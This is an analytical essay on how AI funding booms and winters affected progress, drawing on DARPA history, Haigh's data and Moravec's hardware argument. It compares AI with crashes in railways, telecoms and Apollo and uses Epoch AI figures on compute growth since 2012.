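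DARPA decided to cut funding for AI itself after Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over its computing office in late 1987. Schwartz thought that a small agency should wait for a promising opportunity, as a surfer waits for a good wave, rather than struggle towards a fixed goal whatever the conditions. He accepted that AI was possible in principle, but he thought that computers were still too slow for it, that its existing methods worked only on small problems, and that more money would not produce the new ideas it needed.

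The figures in Roland and Shiman show that Schwartz made serious cuts to AI but not to Strategic Computing as a whole, although *AI Winter* describes his cuts as "eviscerating" the programme. DARPA's combined budget for AI and robotics in that office fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Strategic Computing's total budget peaked at $132 million in 1988, after Schwartz had arrived. He moved money towards faster computers, and within AI he cut expert systems while starting small programmes in machine learning and neural networks. DARPA later restored much of its basic AI funding for 1991.

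Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 without achieving its 1981 goals. That removed the rival whose plans had justified much of the spending elsewhere, but most of the damage to AI funding had already happened. In 1989, DARPA was spending less on AI even though Japan still worried American politicians, perhaps more than the Soviet Union did. Fear of a rival had helped start the boom, but it could not keep money in AI once officials decided that other technologies would help them compete more.

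### What the race bought

Strategic Computing's clearest success was in parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. DARPA helped to pay for the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors. Its designers meant it for AI, but the 1987 model could also handle ordinary numerical calculations, and DARPA placed at least sixteen of them with various organisations. The agency then moved this work into a new programme, High Performance Computing, which concentrated on scientific calculation, so money that Congress had approved for AI helped to build supercomputers for scientists.

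Speech recognition also made steady progress. In January 1986, a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, though it needed about ten seconds to process each second of speech. Schwartz told the Carnegie Mellon researchers that he saw no new ideas in their work, yet he increased the budget for speech, apparently because the work had produced measurable results.

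Planning software was useful because it helped with a specific job that the armed forces already had to do. The navy's Pacific headquarters used an expert system to track which ships were ready and help assign them. By 1987 it could complete in 90 minutes tasks that usually took the staff 15 hours. *AI Winter* says that a later planning tool, DART, saved billions of dollars in the 1991 Gulf War and repaid everything DARPA had ever invested in AI. That claim is hard to check, but even a small fraction of those savings would have covered the cost of the AI research in Strategic Computing.

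By late 1988, DARPA estimated that the programme had also helped students earn 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates in computer science. These graduates could move to other research when expert systems went out of fashion, which makes training a safer investment than any one method.

Other investments produced much less. DARPA cancelled its driverless vehicle, although Carnegie Mellon continued research on the same problem, which contributed to later self-driving cars. The pilot's assistant performed impressively in a 1988 demonstration. Officials then ordered its developers to stop experimenting and produce something that existing aircraft could use, but no such system had entered service by the end of the 1990s. Cyc never achieved Lenat's original aim, partly because its builders could not make such a large body of knowledge consistent. A private company still develops and licenses it.

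According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, the failures had a common cause: many of the programme's goals were premature. Two members of a panel that reviewed the programme for the Pentagon in 1984, near its start, had expressed doubts that AI was ready. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the defence research company MITRE. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve. He recommended investing instead in powerful small computers, which the market was already improving. Three years later, machines of that kind put the Lisp machine companies out of business.

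## How far the AI winters delayed progress

The two AI winters probably delayed progress by years rather than decades, mainly in particular branches such as neural networks, though even that estimate is uncertain. *A brief history of AI* (2021) gives the standard account, in which funding cuts from the late 1960s slowed the field until the 1980s. Thomas Haigh argues that the first winter never happened. Hans Moravec thought AI made little progress for thirty years mostly because its researchers had slow computers.

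### Members, papers and chess ratings

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh examined the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists. Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, then almost tripled to 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it, in what were supposedly the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print during the 1970s.

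These figures are compatible with deep funding cuts, because most of the money went to a few places. In the 1960s DARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. A cut there could remove much of the field's money while affecting few of its members. Haigh points out that people from these laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs, so their troubles may have shaped how the whole field remembers the 1970s. But people can join a society without doing research, so SIGART's figures are a better measure of interest in AI than of how much work its members could afford to do. If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the 1970s meet only the funding condition.

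Haigh does accept the second winter, which he calls a two-decade slump. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Some of those who stopped coming were probably vendors, since the main American conference had begun to feel like a trade show by 1984. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, which meant fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. The slump may not have been worldwide. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

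Counts of papers show neither winter clearly. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013) fitted a smooth exponential curve to the number of AI papers in the database of the IEEE, an engineering society, and concluded that historical events had made little difference. Its formula seems to contain a misprint but probably means growth of about 16% a year. At that rate, annual output would have grown about 200-fold between 1975 and 2012. The early counts are so small by comparison that a curve could fit the whole series well and still miss a serious drop in the 1970s.

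Databases also change what they include. *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (2015) found that the number of AI papers in another database, Web of Science, rose gradually from a few dozen in the first years after 1964 to almost 17,000 in 2006. The number then fell sharply, mainly because the database had stopped indexing a large series of conference volumes.

Ability matters most for AI timelines, but few measures of it other than chess ratings go back far enough to cover the AI winters. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the ratings of chess programs rose steadily from 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Neither winter interrupted this rise. However, computer companies valued the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines, which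 most AI researchers never got to use.

### Inventions without a boom in funding

Several methods that later revived AI date from these decades. DARPA was not the main funder of any of those in the table.

| Method | Date | Developed by | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | 1970s and 1980s | Fred Jelinek's group at IBM | IBM |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) | From the late 1970s | Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, University of Massachusetts | US Air Force |
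| Backpropagation (a way to train networks with several layers) | 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | US Navy and a private foundation |
| Convolutional networks (which look for the same patterns in every part of an image) | Late 1980s | Yann LeCun and colleagues, Bell Labs | AT&T, the owner of Bell Labs |
| Long short-term memory (a recurrent network, which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next) | 1997 | Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Munich and Lugano | Germany's public research foundation |

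Backpropagation solved the problem that had held back neural networks since the 1960s. The network produces an answer, and the program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Over many examples, the middle layers learn to pick out useful features that nobody specified.

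The 1986 paper on backpropagation appeared at the height of the expert systems boom, when money for AI was plentiful but little of it went to neural networks. Total AI funding is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular method received. IBM did not even regard its speech research as AI. According to Haigh, the company wanted a new market for its mainframes, which faced growing competition from minicomputers.

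Jelinek's group had its program learn from a large collection of text how likely one word was to follow another, instead of trying to write down the rules of English. The program used these probabilities to choose between words that sounded alike. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. The basic method had existed for years before most people could afford the computing power to use it.

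Which of these inventions came during a winter depends on the winter's dates, and sources disagree about them. An older version of *AI Winter* dates the end of the second winter to 1993, while a newer version gives 2000. A timeline in the University of New Hampshire's *lecture 27 history* dates it from 1989 to 2011. Long short-term memory came after the winter if it ended in 1993, but if it lasted until 2011, almost everything that led to the current boom came during it, and it is hard to argue that research stopped.

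### Moravec's hardware argument

Moravec estimated that the power of computers grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. In the late 1950s, the few AI laboratories used some of the largest computers in existence. In the 1960s they bought medium-sized machines for a few million dollars, and in the 1970s they used ageing ones. By the mid-1980s, individual researchers had their own workstations, which cost about $10,000 and still provided about 1 MIPS. In 1990, a personal computer with the same power cost $1,000.

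After that, buying cheaper machines saved little, so AI researchers began to benefit from faster ones. The computing power available to individual programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec linked this increase to the progress computers made in the 1990s at reading text, recognising speech and driving cars. If he was right, cheaper chips determined how fast AI progressed, and the chip industry's other customers paid for most of the improvement in chips.

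It is possible to estimate the effect of a funding cut on this view. If a field's computing budget falls to 1/k of its previous level, and the power a dollar buys doubles every T years, the field reaches any given level of computing power later by

delay = T × log₂(k)

Halving the budget delays progress by the time it takes computing power per dollar to double. Moravec estimated that this doubling took two years in the period after the Second World War and 18 months in the 1980s. A permanent 90% cut would have delayed progress by 6.6 years at the first rate and 5 years at the second. These estimates assume that only computing power limits progress and that other customers keep paying for better chips.

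But small AI budgets helped cause the freeze, so Moravec's argument doesn't show that budgets were unimportant. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) explains that funding fell while the number of machines grew, and that spreading the money over more machines used up the gains from better hardware. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* points out that weapons laboratories, by contrast, repeatedly upgraded to new supercomputers.

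His figures also allow a rough estimate of how much more computing power better funding could have provided. A supercomputer in 1990 performed about a billion calculations a second, or roughly 1,000 MIPS. Ordinary AI programs reached that level around 1999, so AI laboratories with supercomputers in 1990 would have been about nine years ahead in raw computing power.

The gain in ability would probably have been smaller. Several AI laboratories received a Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, but hardly used it. Moravec spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot program on a version with 4,096 processors. Because the processors were slow to exchange data, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

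In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether computing power was the real limit. He asked whether progress would speed up if funders dismissed most researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which computing costs halve every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations achieve human-level AI in year 20. If a funder keeps only ten of them and spends $10 million a year on a computer for each, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, which implies that progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on computing power.

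Hanson also objected that Moravec's best examples, such as chess and speech, came from areas that many researchers had avoided because they obviously needed fast computers. They had chosen problems where they thought the main obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge. John McCarthy went further and believed that computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Methods that learn from large amounts of data have since succeeded, which supports Moravec's view, although those methods also had to be invented.

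### Neural networks and machine translation

The strongest argument that the winters delayed progress is that neural networks had too few researchers for too long. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the 1986 paper on backpropagation. The leading AI textbooks of the period left neural networks out or dismissed them. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met "with any degree of success". Students who learned AI from such books had little reason to look for a better way to train neural networks.

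More money in the 1970s might well have produced backpropagation sooner, but today's systems would not have arrived much sooner, because a 1-MIPS computer could train only tiny networks and there was little digital training data. Even after 1986, the first high-profile success only recognised handwritten digits, and Bell Labs' technology did not reach commercial cheque-reading machines until 1996.

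Better evidence of avoidable delay comes from the 2000s. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to speech. Within months, according to an account Haigh quotes, Hinton and two graduate students matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Microsoft had plenty of money and computers, so lack of funding does not explain why it had not done this earlier. The low reputation of neural networks is a more likely reason. If so, the lasting damage came from researchers' belief that the method had failed, which persisted long after money was available.

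Three years later AlexNet, a neural network by Hinton and two students, easily won a major image-recognition competition. It ran on graphics chips, which were cheap because video game players bought so many of them. Better funding for AI in the 1990s could not easily have replaced that market.

Machine translation is the clearest example of research that almost stopped. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes Hutchins as saying that research came "to a virtual end" for over a decade after 1966. But IBM's successful translation research in the late 1980s used statistics from large collections of text, an approach that came out of its work on speech. The abandoned American projects might have continued for another decade without finding this approach, so ending them may have delayed good translation by much less than the length of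 the gap.

The loss of faith in older methods also helped some newer ones. Haigh argues that AI became more varied in the 1990s because the dominant approaches no longer crowded out the alternatives. One alternative came from Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles, who showed how programs could reason with probabilities instead of strict logic. His work strongly influenced the standard AI textbook of 1995. If the expert systems boom had continued, more researchers might have stayed with hand-written rules.

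### Why another winter could cause a longer delay

There are only two AI winters to learn from, and one of them is disputed. The accounts are also one-sided. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, notes that AI researchers and developers wrote most of the histories, usually from an American perspective.

A more serious problem with applying these cases to the present is that AI was a small customer of the computer industry in both winters, so computers kept improving after AI's funders withdrew. Senator points out that specialised AI hardware in the 1980s was made in small quantities, mainly for research laboratories, whereas some of the world's richest companies now make it. Corporate investment in AI grew from about $1 billion in 1985 to more than $252 billion in 2024.

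A large cut today could therefore slow the improvement of AI chips as well as reduce the number that AI companies buy. Suppose a company would otherwise spend the same amount on chips every year, and each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year, as it has recently. After 5.2 years, the chips it buys in a year would provide eight times as much computing power as those it buys in a year now. If the budget halves but chips keep improving at the same rate, the company reaches that level 1.7 years later. If lost sales also slow the improvement to 25% a year, an assumed figure, the delay grows to about seven years. The actual effect on chips might be smaller, because makers of phones and other computers would still pay for better factories.

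Researchers might also leave the field faster than they did in the 1990s, when established professors could keep working on unfashionable ideas. Senator notes that many researchers have since moved from universities to companies, partly because large models need so much infrastructure. A company that loses faith in AI can close a research group within months. Researchers who stayed would have far more computing power than anyone had in 1990, but testing a new idea on the largest models now takes much more than a workstation can provide.

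## What investment crashes did to railways, telecoms and space flight

Other industries have had much bigger investment crashes than the two AI winters. British railways kept expanding in the late 1840s while their shareholders lost most of their money. American internet traffic kept doubling every year after the telecom crash of 2000. But after the last Apollo mission to the Moon in 1972, nobody flew there again until 2026.

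### British railways

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Some early lines paid dividends of 10% a year, and in the mid-1840s promoters rushed to found more companies. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) cites an estimate by The Times of 1,263 new projects in 1845. Subscribers paid a 10% deposit on their shares. If Parliament approved the line, they owed the rest, which the company called in later.

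Campbell and Turner's index of railway shares peaked in August 1845 and had fallen 66% by April 1850. Railway construction peaked two years after share prices. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a mathematician's study of the railway mania. The percentages of GDP are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles of line in service |
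|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 1.8% | 6,890 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 |

In 1848, the third year of falling share prices, the railway network grew by 1,400 miles, more than in any other year between 1830 and 1860. This was partly because a line took about a year to go from approval to the start of construction and several more years to finish. Odlyzko explains that shareholders also kept funding construction, reluctantly, because they had already paid so much that a small return on a finished line seemed better than nothing.

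It could make sense to finish a partly built railway even if it should never have been started. Promoters had promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in at least £2,000 a mile each year. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that the real cost was usually 50% to 100% higher and that the new lines brought in only about £1,000 to £1,500. Suppose a mile costs £35,000 and brings in £1,250 a year, and assume that half of this revenue goes on running the trains. The remaining £625 is a return of 1.8%, at a time when government bonds paid about 3%, so nobody who knew this would start such a line. But if the company has already spent £25,000, the last £10,000 earns 6.25%, about twice what the bonds paid.

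New projects almost stopped. Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of railway in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850. It approved about 9,400 miles between 1844 and 1847, but the network grew by only about 5,200 miles between 1844 and 1852, so much of what investors had planned was still unbuilt.

Railway construction slowed after the crash but continued. Odlyzko's 2012 paper says capital investment had "essentially" ceased by the early 1850s, but the 2010 figures show about £10 million a year, twice the level of 1844. The network grew by about 380 miles a year in the 1850s, which was half the rate of 1844 to 1850 but three times the rate of the quiet years from 1841 to 1844. The boom therefore did more than bring forward lines that companies would have built a few years later anyway. Investors eventually returned, and another mania in the 1860s added about as much mileage as the first, according to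 *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

People used the new lines, and total railway revenue doubled from £6.1 million in 1845 to £12.7 million in 1850, but revenue per mile fell by almost a quarter. In 1855 the *Economist* admired the railways as engineering but called them "great failures" commercially.

Investors had drawn the wrong lesson from an earlier crash. Railway shares also boomed in the mid-1830s, and a panic followed in 1837. Companies kept building, and the network grew from 540 miles in 1837 to 1,939 in 1842. Many of those lines made good profits, so people decided the panic had been a mistake. Odlyzko argues that this led investors in the 1840s to dismiss similar warnings, which turned out to be right. So a fall in share prices was poor evidence of whether the country had too many railways.

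### American telecoms

According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), the telecom boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. Companies laid optical fibre across the United States because they expected internet traffic to grow extraordinarily fast. In September 2000, an executive at the network company UUNET said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a million-fold increase.

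Traffic was in fact roughly doubling every year. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a presentation from 2002, identifies two mistakes: companies believed in a fantastic growth rate for the internet, and then they applied it to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of that network's bandwidth. Voice calls used 45% and grew about 10% a year, and private business lines used another 45% and grew about 40% a year. If those rates held for four years, total demand would multiply by

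0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4.0

This agrees with Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew about fourfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, the length of fibre in the ground grew fivefold. New equipment that sent many signals down one fibre, each in a different colour of light, also raised each fibre's capacity about 100-fold, so total potential capacity grew 500-fold. By late 2002, a single fibre with this equipment could carry 800 gigabits a second, while all the traffic on American internet backbones (the main long-distance links) averaged about 300.

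Even a company with a sensible forecast could fail. Global Crossing, which laid a cable under the Atlantic, assumed that demand would double every year and that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. But belief in much faster growth had made money easy to raise, so rivals were able to get all three, and the extra competition ruined Global Crossing's plan.

The telecoms crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic, according to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). Equipment makers' shares fell furthest, dropping 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, while those of long-distance companies fell 65%, according to the Dallas Fed. By the end of 2002, Odlyzko described capital markets as closed to the industry.

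Internet traffic kept growing through the telecoms crash. Traffic on American backbones rose from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000–140,000 two years later, doubling each year. Odlyzko reported in *The Exaflood* that growth had slowed to 50% or 60% a year by 2008. Lack of money is an unlikely cause of that slowdown, since traffic had kept doubling through the worst of the crash. Falling costs also meant that traffic could grow without more spending. If traffic rises by 50% in a year and the cost of carrying each unit falls by a third, the total cost stays the same.

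The American Prospect cited a New York Times report that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre worldwide, and that only 5% was in use. In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2023) said his impression from conversations with people in the industry was that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market. This differs from the usual story, in which newcomers bought the unused fibre cheaply and built the modern internet on it. The empty conduits were more useful than the fibre. Companies had often buried four and filled only one, and at least some later pulled new fibre through the others.

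*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that the swaps and leases between American long-distance companies were excessive, but that the physical building of their networks was not. However, the study counted miles of route, and a reasonable number of routes could still hold far too many fibres, each able to carry far more traffic than before.

The surplus also did not help where capacity was scarce. Millions of homes still had no broadband because companies had overbuilt long-distance links but not local connections. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all American backbone traffic would cost about $2 billion a year at 2002 prices, out of a market of about $15 billion for non-residential internet connections. Making long-distance transmission almost free therefore saved customers little.

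### Apollo

The Apollo programme's only customer was the American government, which wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon and had less reason to pay once it had. No stock market crash ended the programme. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)*. It was just under 1% by 1976 and 0.75% by 1986, according to a history on the wiki site Fandom. In 2026 it was 0.36%.

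The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, attributes the cuts to a loss of political support after the United States won the race to the Moon. That can't be the whole explanation, because NASA's budget peaked three years before the first landing in 1969. After falling from that peak, the budget remained substantial and fairly steady in real terms, and its share of federal spending shrank further mainly because the rest of the government grew. NASA had wanted a space station, lunar bases and a mission to Mars, but won approval only for a reduced version of the Space Shuttle.

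Flights to the Moon therefore stopped while other space flight continued. Twenty-four astronauts flew there between 1968 and 1972, and twelve of them landed. The next crew, on Artemis II, flew around the Moon in 2026 without landing. NASA plans a landing for 2028, and its administrator describes a "new space race" against China, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026).

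The new programme could use very little of Apollo's equipment. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building new landers, and another company is developing new spacesuits. NASA's administrator wants to copy Apollo's management, which took the agency from its first crewed Apollo flight to a landing in nine months. NASA kept records and experience from Apollo, including the old plans, and knew a landing was possible, but it still lost the ability to carry one out.

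### What an AI crash would leave behind

Railway track and telecom conduits were still useful decades later, but AI chips would not be. In *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that the chips lose most of their economic value within a few years, because heavy use wears them out and newer chips are better. He doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge the largest companies, which could still afford the latest ones.

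If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, as it has recently, it buys 3.3 times as much after three years. A three-year-old chip is then worth at most 30% of its original price, even before counting its higher electricity use. A crash could keep old chips worth using for longer, though, because lower sales might slow the arrival of better ones. A university that could never afford new chips might do a lot with old ones.

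The decline in computing power might be sudden. Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute has been tripling every year, that every chip lasts exactly five years, and that companies then stop buying completely. Because the stock has grown so fast, about two-thirds of it is less than a year old and 89% is less than two years old. Three years after the last purchase, 89% of the compute is still running. That falls to 67% after four years and zero after five. In reality, companies would still buy some chips, and chips would fail at different ages, but research could continue for several years on existing chips before the shortage became severe.

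Buildings and power supply last longer than chips. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that other customers could use new power plants if there was demand, and that long-distance transmission lines would be valuable in many circumstances. But Peskoe thought much of the local electrical equipment built for data centres would probably be unnecessary. If AI investment recovered after a few years, companies could put new chips into existing buildings, much as telecom companies pulled new fibre through old conduits. That would save some of the two years it takes to build a large data centre, but the companies would still have to pay for the chips.

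Some investment leaves no infrastructure behind. In 2000 and 2001, European mobile phone companies spent on the order of $100 billion on licences to use radio frequencies, roughly as much as American companies spent on long-distance fibre. The licence money went to governments and built no networks. Odlyzko counts both the licences and the fibre among the worst investments of the internet bubble.

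### How large the AI boom is

In a newsletter on AI, Parekh (2026) put peak annual investment at 0.5% of American GDP for electrification, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, 2.2% for railroads and 3.6% for AI. The AI figure is doubtful. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so 3.6% would be about $1.1 trillion, more than Epoch AI expected the whole world to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. The figure may include spending abroad or in later years.

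Even at 3.6%, the AI boom would be smaller relative to the economy than the British railway mania, which reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847. Railways then took half of all investment in Britain, a share that could hardly have kept growing even if the lines had been profitable. Apollo was much smaller. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about 0.7% of American GDP, assuming federal spending was about a sixth of GDP that year.

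### Which crashes people remember

People often compare AI to railways and the internet partly because those technologies survived their crashes. Technologies that disappeared after a crash are rarely used as examples, so a list of famous crashes makes recovery look more common than it is. Lisp machines, for example, attracted heavy investment in the 1980s, and their market vanished within about a year. A fair test would start with a list of large investment booms, chosen without regard to how they ended, and count how many of the technologies recovered.

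Railways and telecoms also had passengers and internet users who were already paying before the crashes, and their payments covered the cost of running what existed. AI also has many paying customers, so it is unlikely to stop as completely as flights to the Moon did. But AI timelines depend on companies developing better systems, and continued use of existing ones does not guarantee that. Developing a new frontier model is like building a new railway line, and approvals for new lines almost disappeared after 1846.

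## What measurements since 2010 show about money and progress

AI has not had a funding winter since neural networks took off in 2012, so the evidence from these years is about growth. According to CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet had in 2012, an increase of a little over fivefold a year. The rate has barely changed since 2020, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown another 10,000-fold.

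### Spending, cheaper compute and longer runs

Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 cover both the frontier and the wider chip market.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training such a model | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold (about 6-fold in 2023) |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
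| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since September 2024 | 14 points (6 points for earlier types of model) |

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute and cheaper compute for about one-quarter. A tenfold increase in training compute now takes about 17 months. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase would take nearly six years.

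Epoch AI also divides the growth physically, into more chips working in parallel, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs are already part of spending, because a developer that rents the same chips for twice as long pays twice as much. They need no new chips, but there is a limit to how long a run should last. Suppose the computing power available to a developer grows by a factor g each year, and a run cannot move to new chips once it has started. A run that would take L years if it began now takes L/gˢ years if it begins s years later, so it finishes at

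s + L/gˢ

Starting a training run slightly later would finish it sooner if its length in years, L, is greater than 1/ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor. With fivefold growth, that limit is about seven and a half months. If only chips improved, by 49% a year, it would be two and a half years. Developers short of money could therefore train for longer, which would reduce the effect of a funding cut, although the prospect of better training methods would give them another reason to wait.

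The computing power a dollar buys was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. The sixfold growth in computing power sold in 2023 must therefore have come almost entirely from buyers spending more. Computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which implies that spending on chips has risen by around 70% a year. A frontier training run has needed five times as much compute each year as the year before. Its size relative to the whole market's new chips has therefore doubled annually, which can't continue for long.

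### The slowdown that CSET expected

CSET thought in 2022 that growth in training compute was about to slow, and perhaps already had. Training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and splitting very large models across many processors caused congestion in the data passing between them. CSET thought it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth. It expected them to rely more on better algorithms and on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and had not needed a record amount of compute.

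Whether CSET was wrong depends partly on which growth rate it meant. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2018 that compute for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year, and that rate did not last. But the fivefold annual growth implied by CSET's own comparison of 2012 with 2020 did continue, because companies paid for it. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the surge of 2023. Engineers evidently also eased the congestion between chips, since developers kept training larger models on more of them.

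The three obstacles were real, but how much they mattered depended on how much investors would pay to overcome them. CSET's forecast was therefore partly a forecast of investors' willingness to spend, which ChatGPT changed soon afterward.

### What the extra compute went with

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale (37 of them, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 150. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 126 in March 2023 to only 130 in June 2024, and then to 162 by June 2026.

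The faster trend began with reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves by fitting each to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

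The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting developers had not emphasized in training. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

Training compute grew about fivefold a year both before and after reasoning models appeared, but ability rose 6 points a year before and 14 after. A given increase in training compute therefore does not bring a fixed gain in ability. But reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which figures for training compute leave out, so the new method's gains took more compute than those figures show.

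### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Researchers separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute by holding ability constant. If a new method reaches an old score with a third of the compute, they credit it with a threefold gain in efficiency. Multiplying the actual compute by this gain gives "effective compute", which many forecasters use as a single measure of progress.

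Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better training recipes in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and gave them ten fairly easy tests. For runs of 10¹⁹ calculations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the combined reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

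Some of what people call algorithmic progress is therefore better data. Developers pay to collect and filter data, so a funding cut could affect this part of progress directly.

Other estimates are much higher. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. One likely reason for the difference is that Patel and Han's largest runs used about 1/30,000 of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and some methods help only in large models.

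The compute saved by a new method can grow with scale. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−α) with an old method and C^(−β) with a new one, where C is compute, and the two methods do equally well at some small scale. If a developer then uses n times as much compute with the new method, the old one needs n^(β/α) times as much to match it. If β is 20% larger than α and n is 10,000, the old method needs about 63,000 times the original compute, which is 6.3 times as much as the new method uses.

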